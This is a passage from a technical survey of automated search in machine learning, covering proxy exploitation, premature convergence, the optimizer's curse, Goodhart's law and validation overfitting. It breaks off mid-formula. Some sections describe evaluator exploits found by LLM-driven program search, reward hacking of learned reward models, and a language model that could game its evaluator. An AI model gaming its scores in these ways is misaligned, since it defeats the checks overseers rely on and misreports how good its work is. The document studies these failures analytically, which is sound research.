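# Proxy exploitation and premature convergence in automated search over features, architectures and representations

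## How an automated search works and the two ways it goes wrong

In machine learning, automated search uses a computer program to choose part of a learning system that an engineer would otherwise design by hand. The part may be the input variables a model uses, the layout of a neural network, the numerical representation of data passed to a later model, or a whole piece of code. The program tries many versions, scores each one with a measure that is practical to compute every time, and keeps the best. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces searches over neural networks back to the late 1980s. Research on them became a large field after 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran 800 graphics processors for two weeks and found networks with competitive results on a standard image benchmark and a standard text benchmark.

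An automated search can fail while appearing to work. It may select a candidate that scores well on the measure but is mediocre at the task, or it may stop producing new kinds of answer before finding a good one. Both failures come from the same short procedure.

### The loop

```
history ← empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate ← PROPOSE(history)
    score     ← EVALUATE(candidate)
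    history   ← SELECT(history, candidate, score)
return the candidate with the highest score
```

The loop proposes candidates, and a procedure called the evaluator scores each one. The target is what the engineer wants from a candidate, usually high accuracy on new data after full training. The proxy is the score that the evaluator returns in place of the target.

The loop needs three separate sets of data. A network learns its weights from the training data. The evaluator compares trained candidates on the validation data, which were not used to set the weights. The engineer uses the test data only after the search ends, to estimate the target. Because the loop uses the validation data once for every candidate, perhaps thousands of times, the winner's validation score is weaker evidence about the target than its test score.

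White and colleagues define architecture search formally as

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

In its standard form, architecture search finds, for each architecture $a$ in the search space $A$, the weights $w^*$ with the lowest error on the training data, then chooses the architecture whose trained version has the lowest error on the validation data. Even this standard form minimizes a proxy, because it uses validation error in place of test error. Most searches also replace full training with something that takes less compute.

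### What a candidate is

In a search over features, a candidate is a string of bits, one per input variable, where 1 keeps the variable and 0 drops it. Thirty variables give about a billion possible strings.

An architecture is a graph whose nodes or edges stand for operations such as convolution or pooling, and whose connections show where each output goes. To keep the graph small, many methods search only for a "cell" of a few operations and stack copies of it. Even so, White and colleagues count about 10^35 architectures in NASNet, one popular space of this type.

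A trained encoder turns an image, a sentence or a molecule into a list of numbers called a representation. In a search over representations, the candidates are different encoders, or different layers of one encoder, whose output a later model will take as input. In a search over programs, each candidate is source code, which the evaluator runs.

### Five ways to propose the next candidate

Random search draws candidates without using earlier results, scores them all and returns the best. With a budget of $k$ evaluations, the best candidate should fall in about the top $100/k$ per cent of the space, or about the top one per cent for a hundred draws. White and colleagues report that random search does surprisingly well in carefully engineered spaces, where many candidates are good, and poorly in large and varied ones.

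Evolutionary search keeps a population of scored candidates and creates new ones from them. Selection picks parents, favoring high scores, and the strength of that preference is the selection pressure. A mutation operator changes one parent slightly, while crossover combines two or more. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a simple version. They drew 25 networks at random from a population of 100, took the best of these as the parent, rewired one connection or swapped one operation to make a child, trained the child, added it to the population and removed the oldest network. The size of the draw sets the selection pressure, and with a draw of one the method becomes a type of random search.

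Bayesian optimisation suits searches where each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses it to predict the scores of untried candidates. A formula called the acquisition function picks the next candidate to evaluate by balancing high predicted scores against high uncertainty.

Gradient-based search trains one large network, called a supernet, instead of separate candidates. The supernet contains every architecture in the search space, and the architectures share its weights. DARTS, the best-known method, puts every possible operation on each connection and gives each operation a strength. Gradient descent adjusts the strengths along with the weights. At the end, DARTS keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest, so the final network differs somewhat from the one the search was improving.

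In LLM evolutionary search, a large language model writes the new candidates, usually as code. *TurboEvolve* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as examples. In the common design described in *EvoMaestro* (2026), a database holds programs with their scores. The system picks parents from the database, the model edits one parent or merges several, and the evaluator scores the result before it goes back into the database. Classical operators shuffle symbols without regard to their meaning, so *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) treats the language model's edits as learned proposals rather than blind perturbations.

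One can test whether the evolutionary part of a search helps by comparing it with independent sampling, which draws many programs from the task description alone and keeps the best. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) made this comparison on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, giving each method 64 proposals from the same model and repeating each search ten times. Independent sampling improved little after the first draws, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving. The comparison uses the best score on the 16 traffic traces that guided the search, so it only shows improvement on the proxy.

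### Why the score is only a stand-in

The most obvious reason is computing time. Real and colleagues evaluated 20,000 networks in one experiment, which took 450 graphics processors about seven days. This was feasible because each network was small and trained for only 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then enlarged the best 20 and trained those for 600 epochs. Training all 20,000 for 600 epochs would have taken 24 times as long, or about 168 days, even without enlarging them. Feature selection has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each search in *Fast Genetic Algorithm for feature selection* (Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2024) needed between 1,002 and 2,216 evaluations, and every evaluation trains a model.

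The evaluator also has only a finite sample of data, while the target concerns all future inputs. Real and colleagues validated on 5,000 images. For a network with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than the accuracy gap between many leading designs.

Sometimes nobody can write the target as a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) gives art design and music composition as examples. A person has to judge each candidate and gets tired, so the search switches to a model of that person's taste.

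The proxy score $s$ of a candidate $a$ therefore differs from its target value $t$, and the difference has three sources:

$$s(a) = t(a) + \varepsilon + b(a) + h(a)$$

The first, $\varepsilon$, is random noise. The same architecture scores differently when training starts from different random weights. Averaging $n$ repeated evaluations divides the standard deviation of this noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so four runs halve it (Jin and Branke, 2005, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*).

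The second term, $b(a)$, is systematic bias. An approximation makes the same error each time it is applied to the same candidate, and Jin and Branke stress that repeating the measurement cannot reduce this error. Reducing it requires a measurement closer to the target. The error from validation data shares features of both terms. Chance determined which images fell into the set, but the set stays fixed for the whole search, so retraining a network ten times will not average out the error it introduces.

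The third, $h(a)$, comes from faults in the evaluator's code. It is zero for almost every candidate but may be very large for a few. Suppose an evaluator averages the error over the predictions a program returns without checking how many it returned. A program that answers only the easiest case gets a perfect score. A candidate that scores well through such a fault without doing the task is called an exploit. Later sections describe real exploits.

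The search loop uses only the order of the candidates, so a proxy that rates every network ten points too low still works because it ranks them correctly. Altarabichi and colleagues consider an approximation useful if, whenever one candidate is truly better than another, it also ranks higher on the approximation. An approximation that is nearly exact everywhere can still misorder the top candidates and send the search to a false optimum, Jin's term for a point that is best on the approximation but not on the original function.

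### The two failures in one small search

Proxy exploitation occurs when the proxy rises without a matching rise in the target, whichever of the three errors causes it. It requires no intent, because any procedure that keeps high-scoring candidates also keeps whatever inflated their scores. Premature convergence occurs when a search produces only variants of what it already has while better solutions remain unfound. A search that has found the best candidate should converge, so convergence is a fault only when it happens too early.

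An invented example shows both failures. A search must choose an image classifier from eight networks, each built from 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks that are either all convolution or all attention. The evaluator trains a network for five epochs and reports its validation accuracy. The target is accuracy on new images after 200 epochs. Shallow networks learn quickly, so the short training makes them look better than they are compared with deeper ones. The table gives both accuracies in per cent, ignoring noise for now.

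| Blocks | Convolution, proxy | Convolution, target | Attention, proxy | Attention, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 88 | 76 | 88 |
| 8 | 77 | 91 | 83 | 93 |
| 12 | 74 | 92 | 79 | 95 |

The population starts with the convolution networks of 8 and 12 blocks and the attention networks of 2 and 4 blocks. In each round, the top scorer becomes the parent. A mutation produces a child that is one step deeper or shallower than the parent, or the same network trained again. Mutations never change the type of block. The child joins the population, and the search then removes the lowest scorer.

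In round one, the 8-block convolution network, which scores 77, produces a 4-block child that scores 80, and the search drops the 2-block attention network. In round two, that child, now the leader, produces a 2-block child that scores 81, and the search drops the 12-block convolution network, which had the best target value of the original four. Round three produces another 4-block convolution network, and the search drops the last attention network, which scored 76 but was one step away from a related network that would have scored 83.

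The search shows proxy exploitation because the best score has risen from 77 to 81 while the top-scoring candidate's target value has fallen from 91 to 84. It also shows premature convergence because the population now holds only convolution networks and can never produce any other kind.

Running the search longer makes the first problem worse. If scores vary between retrainings with a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest of thirty retrainings of the 2-block network will score about 83 (the next section gives the arithmetic), which raises the record by two points even though the network is the same.

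Suppose the engineer instead repairs the evaluator by training every candidate in full. From the same start, the 12-block convolution network leads at 92, and its children displace both attention networks within two rounds. The search gets stuck at 92 even though the scores are now accurate. If the engineer keeps the proxy evaluator but restarts from new random networks until all eight have been tried, the search finds the 8-block attention network, which scores 93 when fully trained. It passes over the 12-block attention network, which would score 95, because the proxy scores it four points lower. The search reaches 95 only when the engineer makes both changes.

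More search may therefore cure premature convergence if it reaches new kinds of candidate, but it worsens proxy exploitation, because each additional candidate is another chance for an evaluation error to rank the wrong candidate first. The remedies for proxy exploitation change the evaluator. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021), for example, runs a feature search through several levels of approximation and uses the original function to decide which candidate moves up to the next level.

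Papers do not always distinguish the two failures. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (2023) warns that a search with a large budget may suffer "premature convergence" if it uses an approximate function, and likens this to a search that ends at the optimum of the approximation. By the definitions above, that is proxy exploitation, and an engineer who mistook it for a lack of diversity would search for longer and get a worse result. The score curve is not enough to tell the two apart, because it can be flat both when a search has finished and when it is stuck.

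Premature convergence came from selection in the example, but it can also come from the mutation operator. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so scores played no part. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already occurred.

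### When an inflated score becomes a parent

In any search that breeds from its best scorers, proxy exploitation can lead to premature convergence. Real and colleagues suggest that this happens because training is noisy, so an ordinary network sometimes scores well by luck. If the search removes only its worst members, the lucky network stays in the population, perhaps for the whole run, and has many children, so the search concentrates on its descendants. They therefore remove the oldest network instead, whatever its score, so that a design survives only if it trains well again each time a child inherits it. They call this explanation speculation. Their one direct check was on a toy problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score, and removing the oldest network worked better there.

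*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) finds, through mathematical analysis, that simple searches can cope even when a constant fraction of all scores is wrong, and that they cope best if they never score a parent twice. A candidate whose true score matches a lucky parent's mistaken one is usually a small change away, so the search soon generates it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 2-block network with its lucky 83, because the only other network within one mutation of it averages 80.

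A child candidate is trained afresh, so it does not inherit the noise in its parent's score, but it does inherit bias and code faults. A small change to a shallow network usually gives another shallow network, and short training inflates its score just as much. An edit to a program that contains an exploit often leaves the exploiting lines in place. The next generation then consists of candidates whose scores are inflated for the same reason as their parent's, and a candidate whose score is not inflated has to beat all of them to enter the population.

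## Why the winner of a search is usually worse than its score

A search that keeps the candidate with the highest score tends to keep one whose score is too high, even if the evaluator is right on average about every candidate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average.

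The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option can then win without luck. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper had reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the curse is considerably stronger than it first appeared.

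### The model with normal errors

Suppose a candidate's score is its target value $T$ plus an error $e$, where $T$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_e$. Every value is then relative to the average candidate. Let $s(N)$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 draws, 2.04 for 30, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million, and for large $N$ it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

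The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$, and the best of $N$ candidates has an expected score of

$$s(N)\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

To find how much of that score is real, take any candidate with a score of $x$. On average, its score divides between target value and error in proportion to their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{score} = x] = x \cdot \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

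Knowing that the candidate won adds nothing to this estimate, because winning depends only on the scores. Putting the winner's expected score in place of $x$ gives its expected target value:

$$s(N) \cdot \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = r \, s(N) \, \sigma_T \quad \text{where} \quad r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between score and target value. The rest of the winner's score is error, and this error grows with $N$, so a longer search overstates its winner by more. The thirty retrainings of one network in the previous section are the extreme case, because the target value never varies and the whole gain of $s(30)$, about two points, is error.

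Now suppose that the true accuracies of 1,000 candidates and the errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner scores about 4.6 points above average (3.24 × 1.41), but its true accuracy is only about 2.3 points above average, because half of its apparent advantage is error.

For the second example, let the correlation be 0.6. Searching 1,000 candidates then yields a winner 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94 standard deviations above average. Since $s(24)$ is about 1.95, an exact evaluator would get the same result from about 24 candidates, and the other 976 evaluations only make up for the inexact evaluator's errors.

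In this model, the winner's expected target value still rises with every candidate added as long as $r$ is positive, but very slowly. With a correlation of 0.6, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises that value from 1.94 to 2.92 standard deviations. Raising the correlation to 0.9 and staying at 1,000 candidates achieves the same, so an engineer choosing an architecture score has to weigh its correlation with the target against its speed.

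### Errors that are larger for some candidates

The model gives every candidate an error of the same typical size. Suppose instead that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the 1,000 candidates and 2 for the other half, while target values have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. If all the error were training noise, this could happen because each score in the precise half was averaged over sixteen training runs and each score in the noisy half came from one. The best score averages 6.8 in the noisy half and 3.4 in the precise half, so the winner almost always comes from the noisy half. Its target value averages about 1.4, whereas searching only the precise half would have produced a winner with an average target value of 2.7.

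Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward the average by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. In the normal model, it multiplies each score by $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2)$. When all errors have the same typical size, this removes the inflation from the winner's score but doesn't change which candidate wins. When the errors differ in size, it can also change the winner. The factors are 0.8 for the precise half and 0.2 for the noisy half, which reduces their best scores to 2.7 and 1.4, so the search now picks from the precise half. The correction works only if the searcher knows roughly how large each candidate's error is likely to be.

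### When a longer search finds a worse candidate

Unequal errors waste much of the search, but other departures from the model can make the winner worse as the search grows. The table gives the winner's expected target value under four hypothetical evaluators. In every column, target values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about one.

| Candidates searched | Exact scores | Normal errors, r = 0.6 | Rare fault, r = 0.98 | Curved relation, r = 0.96 |
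|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The rare-fault evaluator is exact, except that it adds 20 points to one candidate in 10,000 at random. A small search will probably never encounter the fault. A search of 10,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and then a candidate with the extra points wins regardless of its target value. At 30,000 candidates, the winner's expected target value is down to about 0.9. It then recovers slowly as the search grows, because more candidates receive the extra points and the best of them wins.

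The two evaluators with correlations above 0.95 therefore perform worse in the search than the one with a correlation of 0.6. Their correlations apply to randomly drawn candidates, but a search returns an extreme one. An engineer who checked the rare-fault evaluator on a few hundred random candidates would probably find perfect agreement.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in an LLM evolutionary search for programs that schedule database transactions. The evaluator never checked that a schedule included all 100 transactions. With one search method, two of forty independent runs produced a program that scheduled only one. It scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. Anyone who had run the method only once or twice would probably have missed the fault.

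A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A search with heavy-tailed errors does not get the slow recovery of the rare-fault example, because it keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models optimisation as accepting only candidates that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit, with errors independent of target values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and target values have no upper bound, the average target value of the accepted candidates also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and target values have much lighter tails, that average falls back to the average of all candidates, so the winner of an extreme search is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

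When the target value and the error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly large target value plus a fairly large error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the target value can be anything. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, score and target value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

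The error in the curved column arises without any randomness in the evaluator. A candidate with score $x$ has a target value of $x - (x^2-1)/5$, which rises with the score up to 2.5 and falls beyond it. Fewer than one random candidate in a hundred scores above 2.5, so the error grows at the unusually high scores that a long search reaches. Evaluators that learn from data are prone to this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a language model toward outputs that were scarce in its evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

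In the curved column, error and target value are no longer independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied such dependence directly. For normal variables, they show that candidates scoring above a high threshold $m$ have an average target value of about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c} \, m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the target value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. Their proof assumes that $a$ is larger than $b$, in which case the fraction is always positive. The same fraction is the slope of target value on score, however, and it turns negative once $c$ is below $-a$. The convolution networks in the previous section were such a case, since each step in depth raised the target but made short training understate it by even more. A negative slope is at least visible in advance, because it shows up in a random sample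 of candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors fall mostly on candidates with low target values. Selection then drives the target value to its minimum, which is worse than the return to average that Kwa and colleagues prove for independent errors. The target value reaches that minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail, so lighter tails are not always safer.

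### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with its target, so selecting for the proxy partly selects for the difference between them. The optimizer's curse is the standard case, whether the errors are equal or unequal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of Goodhart the easiest to beat because Bayesian correction handles it. Independent heavy-tailed errors also belong here. A searcher who knew the tail of these errors would correct for it by rejecting the highest scores and choosing a moderately high one, but few searchers know it that well.

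In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and target changes outside the ordinary range, as in the curved column. *Embedded Agency* says extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart as extrapolation differs from interpolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart arises when a proxy and its target are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the target. For example, informative answers are often long, so an evaluator may learn to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative. This matters especially for searches that edit their candidates, because a mutation can change the feature the evaluator rewards without changing whatever made that feature a good sign of the target.

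Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the proxy. Random mutation involves no such agent, but a language model that writes the candidates and can work out how the evaluator scores them might be one.

### Measured curves for reward models

A reward model is a neural network trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer. Developers use its score as a proxy for human judgement when they train a language model or filter its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early, careful study of how the target changes as selection on this proxy increases.

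Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This is random search with a learned evaluator. The gold model could also score every answer, so they could track the proxy score and the target score together.

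They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Give each ordinary answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, according to the share of answers it beats. Ordinary ranks are spread evenly, while the rank of the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

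$$KL = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 10 answers lies at a distance of 1.4, the best of 1,000 at 5.9 and the best of 60,000 at 10.0. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the average gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gold score rises with $d$, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. A search that passes the peak ends with a worse result than it had earlier. In searches on validation data, this is called overtuning. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing data up to $n$ = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to $n$ = 60,000, where the curve predicted the gold scores well. That prediction is much stronger evidence for the curve than fitting it to all the data afterwards would have been. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead of picking among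 its answers, the curve $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ fitted better.

The curve shows averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. One prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score went back up to 0.55.

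Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which $\alpha$ falls short of the proxy's own slope to regressional Goodhart, which by itself could never make the gold score fall if errors were normal. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. The curved column in the earlier table shows why this is plausible. The winner of $n$ normal draws scores about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is roughly proportional to $d$ when $n$ is large, so a target that bends downward as the square of the score produces a curve of this form. Gao and colleagues found their formula by trial rather than deriving it.

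Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so lost less to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. The experiment compared the proxy only with the gold model, not with real human judgement, so the measured losses leave out any flaw that the two models share.

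### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence is stronger for the general shape than for either formula.

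Kwa and colleagues cast doubt on limiting distance from the starting model as a safeguard. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous reward. When they tested real reward models, the scores that one model gave to 16,000 generated answers looked roughly normal, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards. Its scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light tails may therefore explain why the measured curves are so smooth, but they can't be assumed for a program evaluator with a fault in its code.

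Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one by treating the problem as a choice among normal draws. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and the searcher knows nothing about the rest. If a share $p$ of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the searcher can at best pick the winner of about $2pM$ draws. The possible gain is therefore at most

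$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $K$ is the KL divergence the searcher allows. Beyond a $K$ of about $\ln(pM)$, further selection has no information left to draw on and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, this means that the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the data behind the evaluator.

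To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the square root is not settled. Either way, the returns are small, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

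## Overfitting the validation data when choosing features and hyperparameters

When a data set is small, chance variation in the validation data causes most of the inflation in the top candidate's score. Studies of gene activity are an extreme case, because they often measure thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred tissue samples.

### Skill from pure noise

Feature selection methods fall into two groups, filters and wrappers. A filter scores features without using the model that will be trained on them, for example by how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome. A wrapper trains the model on each candidate set of features and scores the set by how well the model performs.

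Researchers with little data usually measure performance by cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single example. Cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate for a model fixed in advance, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the researcher used all the data to choose the features beforehand.

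Suppose a researcher measures 5,000 genes in 50 patients, 25 sick and 25 healthy, and every measurement is random noise with a standard deviation of one. No model can beat 50 per cent accuracy on new patients. For any one gene, the difference between the sick and healthy averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/25 + 1/25}$, or 0.28. The researcher keeps the ten genes with the largest differences. Those ten differences lie about 3.4 standard deviations from zero on average, so the two groups differ by about 0.95 on each chosen gene.

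The researcher then adds up each patient's ten values, reversing the sign of any gene that is lower in sick patients, and predicts disease if the total is above the midpoint between the two group averages. Those averages are 9.5 apart, while totals within a group have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A patient is misclassified if their total is more than 1.5 standard deviations from their own group's average, towards the other group's, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. Leaving out one of the 50 patients barely changes the averages, so leave-one-out cross-validation gives an accuracy of about 93 per cent, even though the classifier does no better than chance on new patients.

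The researcher had already used the left-out patient's data to choose the genes. If the researcher chooses the ten genes again in every round, using only the other patients' data, the reported accuracy falls to about 50 per cent.

The false accuracy rises with the number of features searched and falls with the number of patients. It would be about 82 per cent with 100 noise genes and 98 per cent with a million. With 5,000 genes and 500 patients, it would be about 68 per cent. The same effect occurs when a genetic algorithm or a language model constructs new features from old ones, and there is no fixed limit on the number of formulas it can try.

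### The gene-expression studies

Around 2001, several papers reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost perfectly. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two of the data sets behind these claims, one with 62 colon samples of 2,000 genes each and the other with 72 leukaemia samples of 7,129 genes each.

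They first repeated a published wrapper search, which built a linear classifier by repeatedly adding the gene that most reduced the leave-one-out error. With three genes, that error was 6.5 per cent on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. They then ran external cross-validation, which repeats the whole gene search in every round, and the errors rose to about 15 and 5 per cent. The genes carried information about the tumours, but much less than the earlier papers had claimed.

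A second experiment used a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each gene a weight, and repeatedly discarded the genes with the smallest weights. Ambroise and McLachlan split the colon samples in half 50 times, choosing genes on one half and testing on the other. The average test error was at least 17.5 per cent for every number of genes. External ten-fold cross-validation on the first half gave an error estimate close to the error on the other half, so the correction works.

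They also shuffled the colon labels at random, which makes a real data set behave like the noise example. The leave-one-out error was about 10 per cent with eight selected genes and close to zero with 128. The external estimates were between 40 and 45 per cent. Random guessing in proportion to the two classes would be wrong about 46 per cent of the time.

*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* found that a fairly large number of publications still made this mistake after it had become well known. The study also describes a milder form, in which the researcher searches for gene sets on the training data alone but uses the validation data both to pick the best set and to report its performance.

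This milder form gets worse as wrapper searches become more thorough. *Overfitting in Making Comparisons Between Variable Selection Methods* (Reunanen, 2003) showed that the cross-validation scores guiding an intensive search can become too biased to compare selection methods. An intensive method may look better than a simple one only because it had more chances to fit the validation data. *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size* (Reunanen, 2004) adds that researchers often find a small set of features that seems to beat the full set, and that this advantage may often be an artefact of having no independent test set.

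According to Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Loughrey and Cunningham (2005) found that genetic algorithms and other aggressive feature searches can overfit the validation data severely enough to substantially reduce test accuracy. This is worse than just an inflated accuracy estimate, because the search has also chosen the wrong features.

A person who tries many methods by hand is also running a search. Boulesteix and Strobl applied 124 classifier variants to gene-activity data to measure the bias from reporting only the most favourable result.

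### Tuning past the best model

A hyperparameter is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the depth of a decision tree. Tuning means trying many combinations of settings, called configurations, and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Each configuration is a candidate in the search loop.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can make a model worse while its score improves. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known formula, so that they could compute the true error, and tuned a classifier on each by minimising its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout tuning, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

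They then compared two versions of the same classifier on thirteen standard data sets. The simple version has one setting, which controls how quickly the similarity between two examples falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate setting for each input feature. Tuning these settings is a soft kind of feature selection, because a setting near zero switches its feature off. Making all the settings equal reproduces the simple version, so the flexible version's best possible result is at least as good.

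The flexible version had the lower cross-validation error on eleven of the thirteen data sets, but its test error was significantly lower on only one, while the simple version's was significantly lower on most. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples, the extra settings cut the cross-validation error by 13 per cent but raised the test error from 16.7 to 22.8 per cent. Cawley and Talbot found a similar pattern when they tuned another classifier by maximising its Bayesian evidence, a score that uses no held-out data.

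They attribute the overfitting to the variance of the score. Tuning needs an estimate whose lowest point lies near the lowest point of the true error, although researchers often value an estimate for being right on average. A score that is always too pessimistic can work well for tuning if it varies little from one sample to another, while the lowest point of an unbiased score that varies a lot can fall almost anywhere.

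### Overtuning, meta-overfitting and test regret

Schneider and colleagues separate three quantities that earlier work had often run together. Let $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_t$ be the configurations tried so far and $\lambda_t^*$ the incumbent, meaning the one with the lowest validation error among them. Write $\text{val}$ for validation error and $\text{test}$ for true error on new data. Then

$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

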